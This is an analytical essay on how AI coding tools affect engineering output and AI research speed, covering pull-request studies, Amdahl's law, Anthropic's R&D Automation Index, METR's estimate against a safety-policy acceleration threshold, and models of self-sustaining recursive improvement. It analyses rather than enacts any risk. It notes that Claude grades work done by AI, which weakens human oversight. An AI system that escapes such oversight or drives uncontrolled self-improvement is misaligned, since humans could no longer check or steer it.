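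After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. A longer queue would explain the slower reviews, but not why more changes needed revision. The likely reason is that engineers were submitting more code and some of it was worse, so each extra pull request took more of the reviewers' time than earlier ones had.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double output

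In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but how much of the rise came from AI depends on the comparison:

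| What the multiplier compares | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, April 2026 against January–April 2025 | 2.31x |
| Pull requests opened per active developer, same dates | 2.09x |
| Each developer with their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72x |
| The same, after removing changes common to all developers in each month | 1.46x |
| Average effect of adoption, using only developers yet to adopt as the comparison | 1.14x or 1.18x |

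The 2.09x figure is a rise from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Like Anthropic's code counts, it is only a before-and-after comparison. He and colleagues use 1.46x as their main estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. In one version of the analysis, it reached about twice the earlier level after nine months.

The last row comes from two methods that address a known weakness of staggered designs. Suppose Ana adopted AI months ago and her output is still rising by 10% a quarter because of it. If Ben adopts now and his output rises by 15%, comparing him with Ana makes AI's effect on him look like 5%. Both methods exclude people like Ana from the comparison group. Their estimates are lower than the others, and neither is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think they are too low, because output also rose steeply in early 2026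 among developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, and the methods treat that rise as unrelated to AI. Some of the rise may have come from AI use that the logs missed. Of the 113 developers who never adopted AI according to the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit for the industry average because the conditions were unusually good. The company encouraged experiments and put no limit on AI spending. Spending on Claude Code alone reached $856 per active developer in April 2026. The company also had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the suggestion by Michels and colleagues that AI helps less in mature code.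 The upper limit applies to the period studied, and better models could raise it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Before June 2025, an engineer who merged twice as many pull requests as usual had probably done more work. Once the company made that number its goal, the engineer could also raise it by splitting one change into three or merging trivial edits. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

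He and colleagues looked for such gaming and found little. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Output changed little when the company announced the target, and rose mainly as each developer began using AI.

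These checks can't show how much the extra code was worth. Longer pull requests could contain wordier code, and some of the extra bug fixes may repair faults that AI introduced. The target also gave the company a reason to make merging easier, which did happen. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

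Applying those last two shares to the monthly totals shows that, before the target, each developer opened about eight pull requests a month that received a written human comment, compared with about nine in April 2026. Almost all of the doubling came from changes that people approved without comment or did not review at all. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so this doesn't prove that the extra changes were bad. But a merged pull request in 2026 was weaker evidence of human scrutiny than one in early 2025, and the company's measure counted them equally.

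Houck and colleagues recommend choosing measures that people can game only by doing something useful. One Microsoft organisation tracked how soon new employees made their first pull request, and managers gamed this by assigning trivial changes on the first day. But even these required newcomers to set up their computers, find their way around the codebase and go through a review, so the gaming helped. A target for merged pull requests lacks this safeguard, because the easiest way to meet it may be to review less.

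### From commits to releases and downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, track the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from lines of code to releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program). They match each developer who adopts an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Using the earlier data reduces the risk that the comparison developer was privately using AI too.

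To check whether developers adopt tools when they are already busy, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose about 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits rose 109% after developers adopted agents that work alongside them, so the timing of adoption could explain only part of that increase.

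The table shows the increases for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Interactive agents work while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents handle a task independently and return a pull request.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
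| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

Dividing the 30% rise in releases by the 180% rise in commits gives a pass-through of 17%. This figure is only illustrative, because both percentages add effects on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to effects on different people who adopted agents in 2025. The study also has no separate estimate of how autonomous agents affect releases, so the 30% excludes them while the 180% includes them. Excluding them from both gives a pass-through of 21%.

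The release figures also cover only about 12% of the developers who adopted agents, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for those who had released something shortly before adoption. These developers were probably more active than average, and interactive agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active. If developers who make releases resemble the most active quarter, the pass-through for interactive agents is about a third (20 ÷ 62). Counting releases also doesn't account for their size. A team that releases monthly may put twice as much into each version without releasing more often.

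Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with a fixed amount of human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the gain at each stage is:

gain at this stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here A is the gain at the previous stage, written as a multiplier. Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.28x. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 1.54x for files, 1.30x for commits, 1.19x for pull requests, 1.13x for projects and 1.09x for releases, close to the observed 1.10x. In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with the later stages. The model is highly simplified and ignores the possibility that developers who spend less time writing code will spend more time reviewing it.

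These effects are for people who adopted the tools, so the effect on all programmers is smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. Comparisons over time can also mislead, because some of the growth came before modern AI coding tools. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that software packages created in 2014 had six releases in their first year. The figure had reached ten by 2019, perhaps because teams had begun to automate their releases, and was about 13 for packages created after ChatGPT.

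App store ratings and downloads provide evidence of how much people use new software. Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Launches also recovered on Google Play and grew in Chrome's extension store. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

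Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users, and that the data rule out a gain from people finding apps that suit them better. The second conclusion is too strong. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but growth in launches of more than half would outweigh that fall, and launches at least doubled by April 2026. More apps may therefore have found a small audience even though total use did not grow. Total use could be flat because the apps are worse, or because more apps are sharing a fixed amount of attention.

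### Whether the missing gains will appear later

AI's defenders can reply that it is too early to judge. The agents in these studies had been in wide use for little more than a year, and a company needs time to turn code into a product and find customers for it. In the GitHub study, the effect on releases grew gradually after adoption, which fits this explanation. At the company that ordered a doubling, gains were also much larger after nine months of use than in the first month.

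It is unclear how much of this growth came from practice. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the later rise in commits to better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that developers' output grew as they accumulated experience with the tool, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When the researchers tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared as large as the effects of the real releases. If better models explain most of the growth, companies can't count on getting the rest of the gain just by waiting for developers to gain practice.

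Another reply is that the benefits appear as better software or internal tools, which counts of public releases and app store listings don't capture. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. The 718-firm study partly fills the second, since it counts whatever work a company tracks, including private software, and it still found no clear rise. But it would miss a small tool that an engineer builds without recording a task. The evidence doesn't show that quality improved. More changes needed revision at those firms. At the company with the doubling target, the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as stable, and AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others.

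The strongest case for larger gains is that companies can automate review too. In *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*, Ng reports twice as many pull requests and 20% fewer bugs per developer. Jellyfish sells software that measures the effects of AI tools, so it has an interest in the result. Ng also says users of AI review made pull requests 82% smaller than non-users. If the doubling compares the same groups, the users changed about 36% as much code (2 × 0.18), so the higher count doesn't establish that they produced more.

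The company with the doubling target is a better test, because AI took over much of its code review while He and colleagues were tracking the code. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that less human review did not cause a sudden rise in obvious faults, but weaker evidence about faults that take months to notice or code that works but will be hard to change.

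Automation also did not make careful human review faster. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge in AI-written code. The company's overall times improved in 2026 because more changes skipped this kind of review.

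When the amount of code rises, the total number of faults can grow even if the fault rate is stable. Microsoft tracks pull requests per incident, where an incident is a fault serious enough to disrupt a running service. Suppose a team goes from 200 pull requests and 10 incidents a month to 400 pull requests and 15 incidents. The ratio improves from 20 to about 27, but users experience 50% more incidents. If the extra pull requests contain little that users want, users are worse off even though the average change is safer than before.

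## From faster engineering to faster AI research

Much of the code at an AI lab runs experiments, so it can speed up research even if no customer uses it. But if each engineer gets four times as much done, the lab's research may speed up by much less, because computing power and the choice of experiments also limit the pace. The best direct estimate of the gain for a whole lab comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which put progress at about twice its earlier speed, mostly because of AI, while staff reported gains of about 12x in their own work.

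### Amdahl's law

Written as a formula, Amdahl's law is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of a lab's work fourfold. That part now takes 15% of the original time, and the other 40% is unchanged. The total is 55%, so the lab works 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 40% would remain, so the lab could never exceed 2.5 times its original speed.

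| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 4x as fast | 10x as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 60% | 1.8x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 5.3x | 10x |

A lab can become four times as fast only if AI speeds up at least 75% of its work, no matter how fast AI makes that part. Once AI is already fast at some tasks, extending it to other parts of the work can therefore speed up the lab much more than making it even faster at those tasks.

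Coding is only one part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Writing code is mainly part of designing experiments, and most benchmarks test software engineering rather than other skills, such as choosing ideas.

An estimate like the 4x from Anthropic's March poll covers everything a person produces, so it already accounts for the parts of their job where AI doesn't help. It leaves out the time a project spends waiting for things other than its staff's work, such as a training run. Suppose a new model needs nine months of preparation and a three-month training run. If everyone does the preparation four times as fast, it takes two and a quarter months, but the training run still takes three. The whole project then takes five and a quarter months instead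 of twelve, which is a 2.3x speedup.

When research is waiting on engineering work, finishing that work faster speeds up the research directly. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause, an obscure debugging flag, in about two hours. The company says this would normally have taken two to three days, and researchers waiting for those jobs saved all of that time. A lab can also reorganize its work to suit the new tools, for example by testing more ideas on small models before a big training run. Amdahl's law doesn't account for such changes because it assumes the process stays the same.

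### Computing power as a second input

A lab with four times the research labour but the same number of chips can prepare more experiments than it can run. Experiments already take up most of a lab's research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

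How much progress a lab gets from extra labour alone depends on how well labour can stand in for computing. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Two common ones, with equal weight on labour and computing, are:

Cobb–Douglas: progress = labour^0.5 × computing^0.5

Elasticity of substitution of 0.5: progress = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ computing)

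Each quantity is a multiple of its starting level. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, 1% more labour adds about 0.5% to the pace of progress, however much labour the lab already has. This assumes that researchers who are short of chips can always make more progress by planning experiments more carefully. With an elasticity of 0.5, labour is harder to substitute for compute. Extra labour adds less and less because people and agents wait for machines, and even unlimited labour can only double the starting pace.

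| Labour, with computing fixed | Cobb–Douglas | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 10x | Just under 2x |

These numbers are illustrations, and neither function is known to describe AI research. With computing fixed, the second function is the same as Amdahl's law with p at 50%. The two give similar results at 4x, but at 100x the first makes research ten times as fast and the second only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu's 2025 attempt to estimate how well labour substitutes for computing was inconclusive. They don't think anyone knows the shape of the function, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones and on how much extra intelligence helps.

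The equal weights are a guess too. If a company spends its money efficiently, the weight on each input should match its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. With a weight of one third, quadrupling labour gives 1.6x under Cobb–Douglas and 1.3x with the lower elasticity.

The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to another estimate they cite, but labs would have bought most of those chips anyway. Holding computing fixed helps separate what AI adds from that growth. AI may also let labs run more experiments on the same chips. If agents rewrote a lab's code so that each chip could run twice as many experiments, the equal-weight results for fourfold labour would rise to 2.8x and 2.7x.

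Running agents also takes computing power. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a lab had to divert a fifth of its computing from experiments to run the agents that provide the fourfold labour, the equal-weight results would fall to 1.8x and 1.3x.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate, the R&D Automation Index, as one of three measurements meant to give the public a view of the company's progress. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions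 of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so in roughly two thirds of it Claude collaborated without leading. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

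Claude models assign the grades, using Slack messages and other internal records of the work. Anthropic probably uses them because people could read only a small sample of what its agents produce. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. With Claude as the grader, AI is judging work that AI did, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The records could also mislead any grader, because they include everything an agent did but may miss what researchers decide in conversation, such as the design of an experiment settled over lunch. Anthropic could measure both problems by having people grade a random sample without seeing Claude's grades.

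In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is good evidence that staff now supervise Claude less closely, but much weaker evidence that work is getting faster, because a lab can raise the share without doing its old work any faster. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, none led by Claude, and then gives Claude 35 extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 take as long as before.

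Even on generous assumptions, most of the gain has to come from work that Claude doesn't lead. Suppose the index measures shares of the time that a fixed set of work used to take, and that Claude-led work now needs no human time. By Amdahl's law, removing that 26% speeds up the whole set by only 1.35x. If the 64% at the "collaborates" level also went twice as fast, the total speed-up would be 2.4x.

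### Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of public safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. A doubling wouldn't count if it happened because Anthropic had started buying chips faster, or if it lasted only a few months after one lucky discovery. Applying the threshold therefore requires an estimate of AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the faster progress that AI causes.

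METR produced such an estimate after working from 12 August to 29 October with Anthropic's internal data. It compared the company's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR put the increase on well-specified tasks at about 2x, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but says this number is very uncertain.

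If the 80% refers to the increase in pace, AI took Anthropic from 1x to about 1.8x, slightly short of the 2x threshold. The range of 1.3x to 3x becomes roughly 1.2x to 2.6x, so AI's contribution could be well below or well above the threshold. With an 80% share, Anthropic's total pace would have to reach 2.25x for AI's contribution to reach 2x.

METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Her conclusion is consistent with the published numbers, but they don't establish it. Anthropic would also have little margin if it argued that it was still below the threshold, since AI's contribution was still growing, according to The Indian Express.

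Anthropic's own estimates rose over the autumn. Mowshowitz writes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. The second figure is below 2x, but "at least 1.5x" doesn't rule out 2x. The 1.7x also measures the change in total pace, so only part of it would count towards the test.

Anthropic's risk reports have been harder to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR later compared the public August report with the private version and other internal data, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development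 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The median staff estimate of 4x from March does not mean that Anthropic had passed the test. Under a Cobb–Douglas function with computing held fixed, quadrupling labour doubles the pace only if labour has at least half the weight. If labour has a third of the weight, staff would have to be eight times as productive to double the pace. If labour has that same weight but the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5, no increase in labour could raise the pace above 1.5x.

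We can run the calculation backwards from METR's estimate. If AI raised the pace 1.8x, and only by multiplying labour, the Cobb–Douglas weight on labour would be 0.42 with a staff multiplier of 4x and 0.24 with a multiplier of 12x. The salary share of one third lies between these weights, so the large multipliers reported by staff and the much smaller one for the lab can both be roughly right. This is only a check that they are compatible, since the polls are weak evidence and AI may also have raised the pace in other ways, such as by making experiments cheaper.

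Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

### Agents that carry out research projects

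OpenAI sets its milestones by what its agents can do instead of how fast the lab moves. In September 2026 it said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

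The agents still need a lot of human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had required human intervention. In October the agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of tasks of that length. If more than half of those successes also needed help, the agents finished fewer than 18% of the tasks on their own. Tasks that take a few days are harder still. But an intervention can be as small as a one-line correction, and a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of that time.

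Agents do best when they can measure their progress with a score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how much their methods closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

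Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

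Agents have done much worse without a score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the research in both cases. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

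Two case studies are too few to establish a failure rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they were better placed than almost anyone to judge whether the agents had learned anything worth knowing. METR's staff came to a similar conclusion about the AI evaluations that models designed for them.

The contrast doesn't match the distinction between engineering and research neatly, either. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests from recent system cards in which models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Debugging is engineering, but it can require the same decisions as research about which explanation to pursue.

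### The dispute over research judgement

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to choose problems that matter and recognise a dead end early. Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. It answers the objection that those choices matter most by arguing that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it argues, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if Claude never acquires taste, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions and leave the rest to agents.

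Amdahl's law seems to support this. If setting directions takes 5% of the work and AI does everything else instantly, the limit is a 20x speedup. But this calculation counts only the time spent setting directions, and those choices also determine how much the rest of the work is worth. Suppose a lab has enough computing power to run 100 experiments a month, and one in ten of those its researchers choose turns out to be useful. If agents then write code for 10,000 more experiments, the lab can still run only 100 a month, so it gets more than ten useful results only if somebody chooses better. If it lets a model choose and only one in twenty is useful, it gets five. Choosing well matters more as experiments become easier to prepare. Anthropic says its employees already produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

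To find out whether Claude's judgement is improving, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

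Anthropic chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong, so a model could do well just by suggesting something different. This would make the percentages badly misleading as a comparison between models and people. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the test only to compare models with each other. The useful result is the rise from 51% to 64%, although with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

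Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This was meant as a check on the judge, and the result makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours Claude's answers. It also shows roughly how far the models have to go. If every decision belonged to one of the two groups, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions in neither group, so the overall comparison could come out differently.

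The decisions in the test are small and were made after someone had chosen the problem. There is some evidence on larger choices. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. Such predictions could save a lot of computing if they work on the ideas a lab is considering. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. A high rating alone is weak evidence, since an idea can sound promising and fail when someone tries it.

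According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used models as assistants and that fully autonomous work was not the main source of progress. If METR's estimate is right, AI has nearly doubled the company's pace while people still make the important choices. That gain did not require better judgement, but further gains will depend on it more as execution gets easier and computing power stays scarce.

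## Whether the gains can keep accelerating

If METR's estimate is right, AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace by October 2026. Progress will keep accelerating only if more gains like this follow. They could come from labs adding chips, staff and money at an ever faster rate, or from AI itself, if each better model speeds up research enough for the next improvement to arrive sooner. The most detailed published calculation suggests that in mid-2026 AI's effect on research was still too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own, though it was getting stronger. That calculation depends on numbers nobody has measured well, and one plausible change to them would reverse the result.

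### From better models to better algorithms and back

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine that includes two METR researchers, build their model around algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method produces an equally good AI model with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

They start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which researchers produce improvements and past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The outcome depends on an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the amount of improvement per year when the current level of efficiency rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays fixed.

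| Elasticity | Yearly improvement after efficiency doubles | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 0.7x | Growth slows |
| 1 | 2x | 1x | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 2.3x | 1.15x | Self-sustaining acceleration |

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research.

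AI adds a feedback loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to a lab's research effort, which produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link weakens all of it. Acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × effort gained from ability × ability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage rise in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates for years, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort triples every year and efficiency doubles, the return is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.63.

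### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues had estimates for two of the three terms. Efficiency was tripling each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Research staff and computing for experiments were also roughly tripling each year, so the return to research was about 1.

The analysis measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past AI models, 1% more training computing was associated with about 0.065 more index points. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as 1% more computing, it also adds 0.065 points, and doubling efficiency adds 4.5. The analysis treats one index point as a 100% change in ability on a logarithmic scale, so 0.065 points is a 6.5% change, and the elasticity of ability with respect to efficiency is 6.5.

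The remaining term is how much research effort rises with each index point. If we call it x, the condition is:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.154

Each index point must therefore increase research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To test whether this has happened, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If the gain was 1x then, and the 4x that staff later reported for Claude Mythos Preview was exactly right, the gain per point is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9%, well short of the 15% threshold. Meeting that threshold over 16 points would have required a gain of nearly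 12x.

Even 9% is too high, because research effort rises by less than staff output does. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, in line with the salary share of training costs, a fourfold gain in staff output adds only about 3% per point.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the loop stayed at that strength, the pace of AI progress would eventually rise to 2.3 times what outside inputs alone could produce, then level off.

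METR's estimate implies that AI had sped Anthropic up by about 1.8x. A loop with a strength of 0.44 would eventually produce that speedup without ever sustaining itself. But Anthropic's pace was still rising, so a much stronger loop that had only recently begun to act could also have produced it.

### How firm the threshold is

The threshold is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected differ widely. Keeping their other numbers the same gives:

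| Estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x a year (pretraining, used in the calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5x a year (the whole process of making a model) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10x a year (the same, from a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a true 4x gain in research effort would be enough. But if effort had been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, perhaps because labs were running many more agents, the threshold in that row would rise to 11% and a 4x gain would again be too small. The 3% figure, which accounts for labour being only one input, is below the threshold in every row.

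The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points together raised productivity 1.2x and the last eight produced the rest of the gain, each of the last eight raised it by about 15%, which is almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The October staff polls at Anthropic are consistent with such a rise. According to The Indian Express, the reported gain with the best internal model was double the gain reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were at most 4.5 points apart, which is about four months of progress at the pace Epoch measures for the frontier. Anthropic was moving faster than it had before, so the gap was probably larger, and the polls are weak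 evidence anyway.

Labs' research spending gives another way to estimate the missing term. If labs spend efficiently, the effort they gain per point of ability equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares better models with more copies of the same model. A 2023 study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3 on Epoch's scale. If running AI researchers took 10% of research spending, the gain would be 1.5% to 3% per point, and the loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* gives the same range. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself if the share rose to about half of research spending.

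Nobody outside the labs knows that share. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend running models for research, and almost no evidence on how much each index point adds to research effort. Estimates of training computing since 2024 are uncertain, and so is how readily labour can replace computing. To fill the main gap, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much more researchers get done with a more capable model. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is an early example, but its 1.8x speed-up applies to one optimisation task. Even if all research sped up that much, the models would have to be less than four points apart to meet the threshold.

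### Acceleration that stops

The loop could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose a lab's training cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of training and then overall progress slows until other parts improve.

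Progress could also accelerate in some abilities and not others. Optimising code makes AI training cheaper, and a program can check the result. Those gains could feed back into AI research while models improved much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. This feedback would then keep speeding up progress on coding benchmarks without similarly speeding up growth in AI's contribution to the wider economy.

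*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit based on generation time, the time needed to go from one AI system to an improved successor. If successive generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many fit into a year and the mathematical curve rises to infinity, though in reality some physical limit would intervene first. If no generation can take less than two months, at most six fit into a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

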